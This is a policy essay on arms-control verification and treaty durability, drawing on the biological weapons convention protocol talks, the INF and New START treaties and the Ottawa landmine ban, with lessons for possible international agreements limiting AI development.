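American doubts rested partly on mock inspections that the United States ran from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university and medical school laboratories, and its own biodefence sites. The inspectors did not know the sites or their staff, and the teams included microbiologists, weapons experts and interpreters. They tested several of the measures under discussion, from general "transparency" visits to investigations of an alleged attack.

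Only investigations of alleged use could reliably establish or rule out a violation. After the general visits, the inspectors were less confident that a legal site was obeying the convention than before they arrived. Zelicoff gives three causes. A vaccine plant has every hallmark of a weapons plant except the last step, loading the agent into a weapon. Laboratories rarely keep central records of their organisms, so honest declarations contain errors that look like concealment. Working practices also vary widely between sites.

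Zelicoff does not report the number of inspections or their error rates, and he accepts that the exercise was far from exhaustive. He says a member of the National Security Council staff kept the results from other governments until late in the talks, so the Ad Hoc Group spent years debating visits without the best available evidence.

To illustrate what the results could mean with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100 sites make weapons, and that inspectors find suspicious signs at 9 of those 10 but also at 72 of the 90 lawful sites. Signs then turn up at 81 sites, of which 9 make weapons, so finding them should raise an inspector's estimate of guilt only from 10 to 11 per cent. An inspector who expects such signs at only 18 of the lawful sites will instead raise the estimate to 33 per cent (9 out of 27). If that inspector accuses every site with suspicious signs, 72 of the 81 accused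 will be innocent.

Inspectors who read the evidence correctly should, on average, become slightly less suspicious of lawful sites after seeing them. If the American teams consistently became more suspicious, they had the wrong idea of what a normal laboratory looks like. Experience could have corrected that, but it would not have made the visits much more informative, because a correct reading in this example moves the estimate by only one percentage point.

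After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice and demand any document. In 1995, after finding that Iraq had imported far more growth medium than its hospitals could use, they got it to admit that it had produced biological agents. Their directors regretted that they never uncovered the full extent of the germ programme, and Zelicoff treats this as proof that inspection fails even with unlimited access. That goes too far, because the inspectors did establish that a violation had occurred, which is more than anyone had managed under the convention.

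### The American rejection of July 2001

The Ad Hoc Group met on 23 July 2001 to finish the protocol. Over the next two days, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support it "even with changes". The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) details the objections.

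Mahley argued that the protocol would miss cheats. By his government's count, the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of sites capable of work relevant to the ban, and the list changed constantly. The protocol would cover a small and almost arbitrary selection of these, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would also be in the countries least likely to cheat, because those countries had the most biotechnology.

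Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had chosen to list only the most relevant sites, not every capable one. National surveys suggested manageable numbers, with 30 to 50 sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 across the five Nordic countries. The United States was now complaining that the list was incomplete, but it had itself persuaded the group to shorten the list of biodefence and production sites.

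These replies show that the system was workable, but they don't answer the main objection, which is that a cheating government could work somewhere it had no duty to declare. Under the 1946 plan for atomic energy, an undeclared uranium mine would have been a violation in itself. Finding an undeclared biology laboratory would have proved nothing, because it would usually have been an ordinary laboratory below the protocol's thresholds. The protocol would still have made cheating more awkward, since a government could not have safely used its best declared laboratories and would have had to keep their staff from talking.

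Mahley's second concern was commercial secrets. A competitor can learn from a drug factory's total capacity how large a market the company expects, and from the layout of its equipment how it keeps costs down. The protocol let companies shield such details from inspectors, but a company that did so often might look as if it had something to hide. Pearson and colleagues answered that declarations would require no commercially confidential information. CSIS (2004), a Washington research institute, later reported that groups of industry experts had developed a way to monitor plants without exposing trade or defence secrets. This claim still needed testing three years after the rejection, and CSIS brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trials of the method.

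The same problem was worse in biodefence, where the United States had the largest programme that any participant had described. Scientists who develop a vaccine against a weapon may need to handle the agent and study how it spreads. Full declarations would show an enemy which attacks the country could not stop, but generous exemptions would let a cheating country hide weapons work. Mahley concluded that no wording could solve this. Yet secret defensive work is also what most alarms other governments. Pearson and colleagues cite historical research showing that, before 1945, mistaken beliefs about a rival's programme could lead a country to start its own.

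Supporters also pointed out that the United States had changed its position. In 1994 Mahley had said that declarations and site visits could provide "a solid foundation for the verification regime". In 1998 the United States and 28 other states called for a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States submitted only about 16 of the Ad Hoc Group's more than 450 working papers, while Britain submitted 44. This record weakens Mahley's claim that his government had been raising the same basic objections since 1995, though it doesn't show that the objections were wrong.

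### Could a weak protocol be worse than none?

*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American officials went further, claiming the protocol would do harm by creating "a false sense of security". Some information is generally better than none for a government that knows how little a visit that finds no violation proves. The harm would therefore have to come from governments that overrate the result, from the cost of the visits, or from other protections that states give up in exchange.

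Overrating the visits is a real danger. A state that cheats and passes a visit can cite the result against its accusers, and governments that want to avoid a confrontation have a reason to accept it. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly cleared Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. But governments later responded to that failure by strengthening the agency's powers, which they could do because an inspectorate already existed. Zelicoff expected several European governments to treat the protocol as a similar first step toward stronger measures, and he saw this as a reason to oppose it.

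The fear of losing other protections was also reasonable during the talks, because some delegations demanded that states dissolve their export-control groups once the protocol took effect. But the chairman's text did not grant that demand, as Zelicoff himself acknowledged.

Assessments of the protocol depend largely on which states it was meant to influence. In *A Tough Call*, Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther judged that it would improve compliance among states that sincerely wanted to comply, and treated catching determined violators as a separate problem. The United States judged the protocol mainly on whether it would catch those violators. The US delegation wanted measures with at least an even chance of detecting a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. The protocol would almost certainly have failed that standard, which, according to Zelicoff, no other government ever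 discussed in detail.

The comparison with "none" also needs care, because the convention had already produced false assurance without a protocol. For nearly twenty years, the Soviet signature gave a false impression of compliance. The argument is therefore strong against presenting the protocol as verification but weaker against adopting it as a modest source of information. Washington rejected the protocol in either role. Zelicoff had expected it to ask for a smaller protocol limited to investigating specific suspicions, the kind of measure that did best in US trials.

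### Twenty-one years of deadlock

The other governments considered continuing without the United States but quickly dropped the idea. An inspection system that excluded the country with the largest declared biodefence programme would have had limited value. At the review conference that autumn, during the deadly anthrax letter attacks in the United States, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year without a final declaration. For the next two decades the parties mostly discussed national laws, laboratory safety and disease surveillance.

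The 2022 review conference reopened the question by creating a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, and verification is one of its seven topics. It missed its target of finishing in 2025, and that December delegates had agreed on only about half of its draft report (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of August 2026 the share had reached 93.5 per cent, including passages that delegates had accepted only informally (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

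That percentage overstates the progress. Agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails, and the chairman had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including trade restrictions and the role of consensus in any new bodies. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. On verification, the draft would only set up another working group, open to all parties, to discuss possible methods. Adopting the whole draft would therefore return the parties roughly to where they were in 1994, when they gave the Ad Hoc Group its mandate.

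The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Some delegates had already privately wondered about using another forum, perhaps the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That might help investigate attacks, but it would not cover secret production.

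Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the ban a major part of the credit. This supports the view that losing the protocol did little damage. The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because a successful secret programme would look the same from outside as no programme.

### The American offer to verify the ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This looked like a reversal after 24 years of American opposition to a verification protocol. Several analysts, including Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment, responded by suggesting how such a system might work.

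The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, describes how little followed. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan. The American delegation submitted no paper on the idea to the working group that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, such as helping states complete their voluntary reports, flagging risky research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The speakers avoided a question about how anyone could ensure that the system worked.

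Some of these uses could help. By comparing a country's declarations with its equipment imports and scientific publications, software might suggest where to look, roughly as the defector did for the experts who visited Biopreparat. But the convention still gives nobody the right to inspect those places, and software can't distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant if the evidence is the same for both.

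Others want to limit what AI can contribute to biological weapons. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on such limits "disconnected from reality".

### How far AI resembles biology

Much AI work would be as hard to inspect as biology. Once a developer has trained a model, other people can adapt it and run it on much smaller machines in ordinary offices, and no government could keep a complete list of them. The knowledge is dual-use in the same way, since a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. Inspectors might also expose AI companies' secrets, including their training methods and the models themselves. Competitors could infer a company's plans even from a record of how much computing power it uses, much as they can from a drug plant's capacity.

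The two fields also lack a convenient physical sign of a violation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but find no comparable test that can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

A germ weapons programme can begin with a vial of bacteria and equipment that any brewery or vaccine maker might own, but training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and enough electricity to supply a town. Inspectors could therefore hope to list nearly all the sites able to train a frontier model, which the Ad Hoc Group could never do for laboratories. A large undeclared data centre would also be suspicious in itself.

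Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to establish what its chips were doing, and would face the same difficulty as the teams in the vaccine plants. The history of the biological weapons ban therefore counts more strongly against agreements that limit how people use or modify AI than against limits on the largest training runs.

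## Nuclear missile treaties that were verified and still ended: INF and New START

Two verified nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow provide better evidence of whether verification keeps a regime in force than the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 lasted until August 2019. New START, which capped long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

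### Abolishing a class of missile

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometres. It could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States, and some European governments doubted that Washington would risk its own cities to defend them. In December 1979 NATO decided both to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and to offer Moscow talks. Few people expected the Soviet Union to give up the SS-20 entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

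Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but kept missiles launched from ships and aircraft. A total ban is easier to check than a cap because a single missile proves a violation, so inspectors need not count the rest. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but each side secured the removal of missiles it feared, which the Baruch Plan had never offered the Soviet Union on acceptable terms.

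The Soviet Union also dropped its long resistance to foreign inspectors. By July 1987 it had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch the destruction and open its missile sites, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. Inspectors checked the initial lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, returned to sites at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. Because the American missiles were based in allied countries, the United States needed separate agreements with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany to admit Soviet inspectors. A joint Special Verification Commission worked out the practical details and met 26 times in 13 years, according to the U.S. State Department.

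The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lapsed in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. When Russia later began work on a new missile, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

### Detection without an agreed response

Russia probably began developing the missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had concealed the missile's purpose by testing it from two kinds of launcher. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile that it could fire from a truck.

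American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared Russia in violation in 2014. They gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but told the public little and did not name the missile until late 2017. By then Russia had apparently begun deploying it. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 without result. On 8 December 2017 the United States announced economic measures against the organisations involved and research on a missile of its own, and promised to stop both if Russia complied. The commission met again the following week, also without result.

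Russia at first refused to acknowledge the 9M729 missile. Once Washington had named it, Russian officials described it as an upgraded short-range weapon that had flown less than 480 kilometres. They also accused the United States of violating the treaty, arguing that American armed drones met its definition of a cruise missile, that target rockets used in missile defence tests were themselves banned missiles, and that Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the Romanian launchers could not be converted. Washington refused, because displaying the missile would not show how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it.

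The complaint about the launchers had some substance. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used an Mk-41 launcher to fire a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the launchers in Romania had a different configuration. The two sides never settled that question while the treaty was in force, because neither would accept the other's test of compliance.

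The strategist Fred Iklé had foreseen this kind of impasse in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* The INF Treaty gave the parties a place to complain and a right to leave on six months' notice, but no agreed response short of leaving. To see why that mattered, suppose, using invented numbers, that the treaty is worth 6 to the United States when both sides comply and 4 when Russia cheats a little, while having no treaty is worth 3, because Russia could then deploy the missile openly. Leaving over a little cheating would make the United States worse off, so Russia can ignore the threat to leave. James Mattis, the US Secretary of Defense, said in early 2017 that the missile would give Russia no significant military advantage, which suggests that tolerating it did the United States little harm at first.

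An agreed remedy short of withdrawal could have changed Washington's decision. For example, if the INF Treaty had let the injured party build one missile for every banned missile the other side built, Washington could have responded without giving up all the other limits. But this would have required a way to establish the violation and European governments willing to host the missiles.

### China, the unbound third power

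China never joined the INF Treaty and built up a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would break the treaty if China were a party. Russia had similar worries about its neighbours. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries to accept the ban, but none did.

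China's missiles made leaving the treaty more attractive to Washington. If, in the example, being free to station missiles in Asia is worth 2, the value of having no treaty rises from 3 to 5. Washington then stays if Russia complies but leaves if Russia cheats, because staying while Russia cheats is worth only 4, so it takes both China's missiles and the violation to end the treaty. If the same freedom is worth 4, having no treaty is worth 7, and China's missiles are enough to make Washington leave even if Russia complies.

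The evidence does not clearly show whether the United States left the INF Treaty because of Russia's violation or because of China's absence from it. President Donald Trump cited both when he announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. Six weeks later his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply, which implied that the United States would stay if Russia did. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. A threat from a country outside an agreement can also lead smaller countries to withdraw, as when several of Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban.

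### How New START worked and how it lapsed

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Its predecessor had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so officials counted launchers and multiplied by that number. Under New START, they counted the warheads actually on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, but counted each bomber as one warhead.

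Under New START, each government gave the other detailed figures on its forces twice a year and sent notices when weapons moved or changed status. Each could also carry out 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then opened it with covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A wrong count on the chosen missile would have cast doubt on the whole declaration. According to the U.S. State Department, both sides used all 18 inspections in the first year and had exchanged more than 2,200 notices by early 2012.

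The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia exempted all its bases from inspection, saying that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling. American officials replied that the inspectors could take commercial flights and that Russia was misusing the exemption, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. That November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission the day before it was to open.

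President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, complaining that the United States wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. The treaty did not provide for suspension. Russian officials invoked a "fundamental change of circumstances", a ground recognised in the Vienna Convention, but the legal analysis site Lawfare judged the suspension invalid. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing inspections to induce Russia to comply. This reciprocal response was legally straightforward, but it left both governments with less information, and Russia did not resume participation.

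The United States and Russia both said they would still observe New START's numerical limits. But by January 2025, the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads during the previous year, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549.

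In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a new and better one. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Moscow would keep to the old limits as long as Washington did.

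Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended letting New START expire on the grounds that it omitted Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, some of its new long-range ones and all of China's. According to RFE/RL, he told delegates in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China declined to join negotiations and repeated that the countries with much larger arsenals should cut first.

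A simplified calculation shows why a third arsenal makes a two-party limit hard to maintain. If the United States and Russia each deploy 1,550 warheads and China deploys 300, Washington's two rivals have 1,850 between them. If China then grows to 1,500, the United States needs about 2,555 warheads to restore the original ratio between its arsenal and their combined total. Russia would then want the same number, which would upset the ratio again. Equal limits for Washington and Moscow would restore it only at 7,750 each, five times the old ceiling. The calculation assumes that Washington must keep pace with its rivals' combined total. A government that needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate has much less reason to expand its arsenal in response to China's growth.

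The United States has not settled that question. In August 2026 Pentagon officials previewed a review that favoured more short-range nuclear options, but did not say whether the long-range force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Congress had already funded reopening missile tubes on submarines and ordered planning to put more warheads on land-based missiles. In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

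On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). One possible opening was that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes. But Trump said the same morning that the Chinese would ask him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their build-up.

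### Which cause was enough?

If a treaty lasted for years under some strain, that strain was not enough to end it at the strength it then had.

| Cause | What the treaties withstood |
|---|---|
| Detection without an agreed response | INF lasted five years after the public finding of a violation |
| A third power outside the treaty | INF lasted 31 years without China, though China's build-up came mainly in the later ones |
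| New weapons | Washington and Moscow extended New START in 2021, three years after Putin unveiled several new weapons |
| A fixed expiry date | New START could not continue beyond February 2026 |
| Worsening relations | Both treaties outlasted Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, INF by five years and New START by nearly twelve |

Only the expiry date was legally sufficient to end New START. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five, which the parties had used. An expired treaty can still be replaced, as when New START took effect fourteen months after the original START treaty lapsed in December 2009. But an expiry date changes what happens when governments do nothing. The INF ban would have continued until a party withdrew, whereas New START's limits would lapse unless both governments agreed on something new.

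The lack of an agreed response to violations was probably not enough by itself to end a treaty. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. That treaty had no agreed penalty either, but after relations had greatly improved, Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Bad relations were the main cause of the disruption to New START's inspections, but Putin's 2025 offer suggests that Moscow still found limits acceptable.

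New weapons were more a source of complaint than a reason New START ended. The treaty covered some of the systems that Putin unveiled in 2018, and the United States and Russia could discuss others in the treaty's commission, though neither had to accept new limits. The United States had also knowingly left short-range weapons out of the treaty in 2010.

There is a stronger case that a third power is enough to end a treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from countries other than Russia, not because of Russian cheating. The INF Treaty most plausibly ended because China was outside it and a violation remained unresolved. New START ended because it reached its expiry date and the United States objected to a treaty that did not limit China.

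### Decades of restraint

Calling these treaties failures can be misleading. The INF Treaty removed an entire category of weapon and introduced inspection methods that later agreements copied, according to NTI, a group that works on nuclear security. Even Moscow, in its statement on New START's expiry, credited the treaty with curbing an arms race and making forces more predictable, BusinessDay reports.

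The INF Treaty offers a test of Susan Strange's doubt about whether regimes change behaviour. The United States changed its conduct within weeks of the treaty's end, and in 2024 it took a launcher for missiles the treaty had banned to the Philippines. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine the same year. The treaty had evidently restrained the United States, and it had at least forced Russia to disguise what it was doing.

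The evidence for New START is more mixed. In February 2011 the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,537, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. *New START Data* (Kristensen 2017) reports that the American number had fallen to 1,393 by September 2017, a cut of 23 per cent. Russia was already under the limit when the treaty began, so the treaty mainly capped its deployed warheads. Part of the American reduction came from closing submarine tubes, which Congress has now paid to reopen. Neither country had announced by late 2026 that it was exceeding the old limits, but neither could inspect the other to check.

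A temporary agreement can therefore be well worth having, but its end may be more dangerous for AI than it was for missiles. When the missile treaties ended, both countries could still retaliate against any attack, so neither faced sudden defeat. A government that stopped advanced AI development and then discovered a breakout might have no comparable protection.

### A two-power agreement on AI

An agreement between the United States and China would cover many of the most capable AI developers. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Much research on such agreements concerns verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. They judge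 that states could eventually verify compliance, but the technical methods still need substantial development.

Even good monitoring would leave a gap like the one Russia exploited with its two kinds of test. If an agreement capped the computing power used to train a model, a government could have two companies each train part of a system below the cap and combine the parts later. Inspectors might see two lawful projects, so they would need a rule for judging them together.

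The parties would also need to agree beforehand on what happens after a finding of violation. They might give the accused government 30 days to open its computing records and, if it refused, allow the other side to exceed the cap by a matching amount. The INF dispute took eleven years from the first suspicions to the treaty's end. Washington could tolerate the delay because the missile brought Russia little advantage. Fast AI progress would allow far less time. If the system itself is dangerous, a matching increase is a poor remedy because it produces a second dangerous system.

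Companies make the third-party problem harder. Missile factories worked for the two governments that signed the treaties, but private companies lead AI development and can place data centres abroad. The INF agreements with the five host countries are a useful precedent for inspecting those data centres. They would not help with a third country's developer that uses its own chips in that country.

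Suppose Washington and Beijing freeze their most advanced AI work when outside developers are 18 months behind, and restarting it would take six months. If the outsiders keep advancing at the leaders' former pace, the freeze can last 12 months before either party risks losing its lead. After that, both have a reason to leave even if neither has cheated. Hidden work by the parties themselves could weaken the freeze further. Denying chips to outsiders could lengthen the 12-month period, though better training methods would shorten it again.

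Naval negotiators faced the same difficulty in the 1930s. Britain, France and the United States agreed in 1936 to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them build larger ones if an outsider did. Japan stayed out and refused to disclose its plans, so in 1938 the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could include a similar clause that raised its cap if an outside developer exceeded it. That would give the parties less reason to withdraw, but it would also permit the more dangerous systems they had meant to prevent.

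## The landmine ban: leaving a blocked forum, and what it cost

Either of two governments could end the missile treaties. In the 1990s, by contrast, a group of smaller states banned a weapon without waiting for the main military powers. Their treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, prohibits anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It had 162 parties in late 2026, but China, Russia and the United States have never joined, and five European countries near Russia have left.

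### From Geneva to Ottawa

The CCW already had a protocol on landmines, and its parties met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen it. Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but because the parties decided by consensus, the states that used mines most were able to block it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The revised protocol of May 1996 only limited how armies used mines. Anti-personnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find, and those outside marked and guarded areas had to self-destruct after a set time. Governments could delay the main requirements for nine years.

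That October, Canada hosted a planning conference for 50 states and 24 observers. At its close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Canada worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of citizens' groups, and deliberately bypassed the UN bodies that decide by consensus.

The organisers also limited full participation in the final talks, held in Oslo in September 1997, to governments that had endorsed a total ban. Ninety-seven states had declared their support for one that June. If the full participants could not all agree, two-thirds of them could adopt a text.

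The United States also tried to change forums. It first sought to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, but its members could not agree to start negotiations. American diplomats then joined the Oslo talks and asked for an exception for South Korea, a longer transition and a right to withdraw during a war. The other delegations refused and adopted the treaty without American support. The United States did not join, but its objections would have stopped the ban altogether in the CCW, which required consensus.

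In December 1997, 122 countries signed the convention in Ottawa. It took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

| | CCW mines protocol, 1996 | Ottawa Convention, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Armies may use mines that meet technical standards | Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines |
| Existing mines | States keep those that meet the standards | States destroy stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten |
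| Adoption | Consensus | Two-thirds majority, if needed, among supporters of a ban |
| China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States | All joined | None joined |

The weaker protocol still has some value because it applies to the countries with the largest stocks (last row). But it permits most military use of mines, so Russia's membership has done little to limit its minelaying in Ukraine.

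Norway repeated the method after CCW parties failed in 2006 to agree on negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Willing states finished the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The CCW kept working on a weaker alternative, and in 2011 the United States backed a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states rejected it because it would have legally approved newer ones. Supporters of strict rules can also block agreement under a consensus rule. In this case, they gave up a partial limit on the countries with the largest arsenals to protect a complete ban that those countries had not joined.

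### What the ban achieved

By 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report. Only Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines and still held stocks. Global Rift reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024, and that 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of.

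Casualties have fallen since the 1990s, but unevenly. The campaign counted about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, but more than 8,000 in 2016. MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that the total for 2025 was 6,929, up 10 per cent in a year. In a joint statement with other groups, Norwegian People's Aid (2025), another mine-clearing charity, called the convention a remarkable success and compared the number of victims with "the epidemic-like levels of the 1990s". The comparison is fair over the whole period, but it leaves out the rise since 2013.

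These totals are a poor measure of whether governments obey the ban, because they also include people hurt by unexploded bombs and by mines from earlier wars. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, largely because civilians returned to mined areas after the Assad government fell. Armed groups also add to the totals by using improvised mines, which the treaty bans even though these groups cannot join it. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024. The count for factory-made anti-personnel mines is a better measure of what governments do. It was 1,540 in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total, and had tripled since 2020.

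The convention has no inspection body. Members report on their own stocks and can ask each other for explanations, and campaigners do much of the monitoring from public information. This works well for counting destroyed stockpiles, which governments like to publicise, but less well for disputed incidents. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it. More than a year later the campaign reported evidence of new use there but could not confirm who was responsible, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

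### Did the ban restrain countries that never joined?

Supporters argue that the ban made landmines shameful even for governments that rejected it. Landmine Monitor (2022) found that most of the 33 countries then outside the treaty still followed its key provisions. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in its long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. More than 50 countries once made these mines, but by 2025 the campaign listed only 12 as producers, and just four of those (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing them.

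A country with no use for mines behaves just like one that is ashamed to use them. Most of the 33 countries were not fighting a war in which mines would have helped much. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq were patrolling among civilians and had little reason to lay minefields that could injure their own soldiers. The timing also weakens the case that the treaty caused American restraint. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so public concern may have produced both.

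A better test is how outsiders act when mines would be useful to them, and several have used or supplied them. India and Pakistan laid mines on a huge scale along their border during the 2001–2002 crisis. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has increased its use during the civil war. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing its export policy. Governments outside the treaty have also kept the means to resume using mines. States still hold millions of anti-personnel mines, according to a UN report summarised in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

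The stigma probably had some effect, since governments that could have made and sold mines cheaply gave up the trade. But it seems to have worked mainly where governments lost little by giving up mines. The record for cluster munitions is similar. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in 2025, and none had signed the treaty banning them, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026).

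### The withdrawals

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It argued that it needed every available means of defending its territory against Russia. That summer Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, the landmine ban, which no country had left before. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026.

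In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report, Finland said that it had acted on an assessment of its defence needs and remained committed to the convention's humanitarian aims. Mines can slow an advancing army and give a small force time to bring up reinforcements, which matters to countries with long borders and a much larger neighbour. Against this, Mark Hiznay, an editor of the campaign's Landmine Monitor (2025), warned that clearing the land afterwards and helping the new victims can take decades. In Ukraine, mines and unexploded weapons may already contaminate almost a quarter of the country's territory.

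All five governments gave six months' notice before leaving and did not secretly stockpile mines while they were members. This suggests that they took the obligation seriously and that the treaty restrained them until they left.

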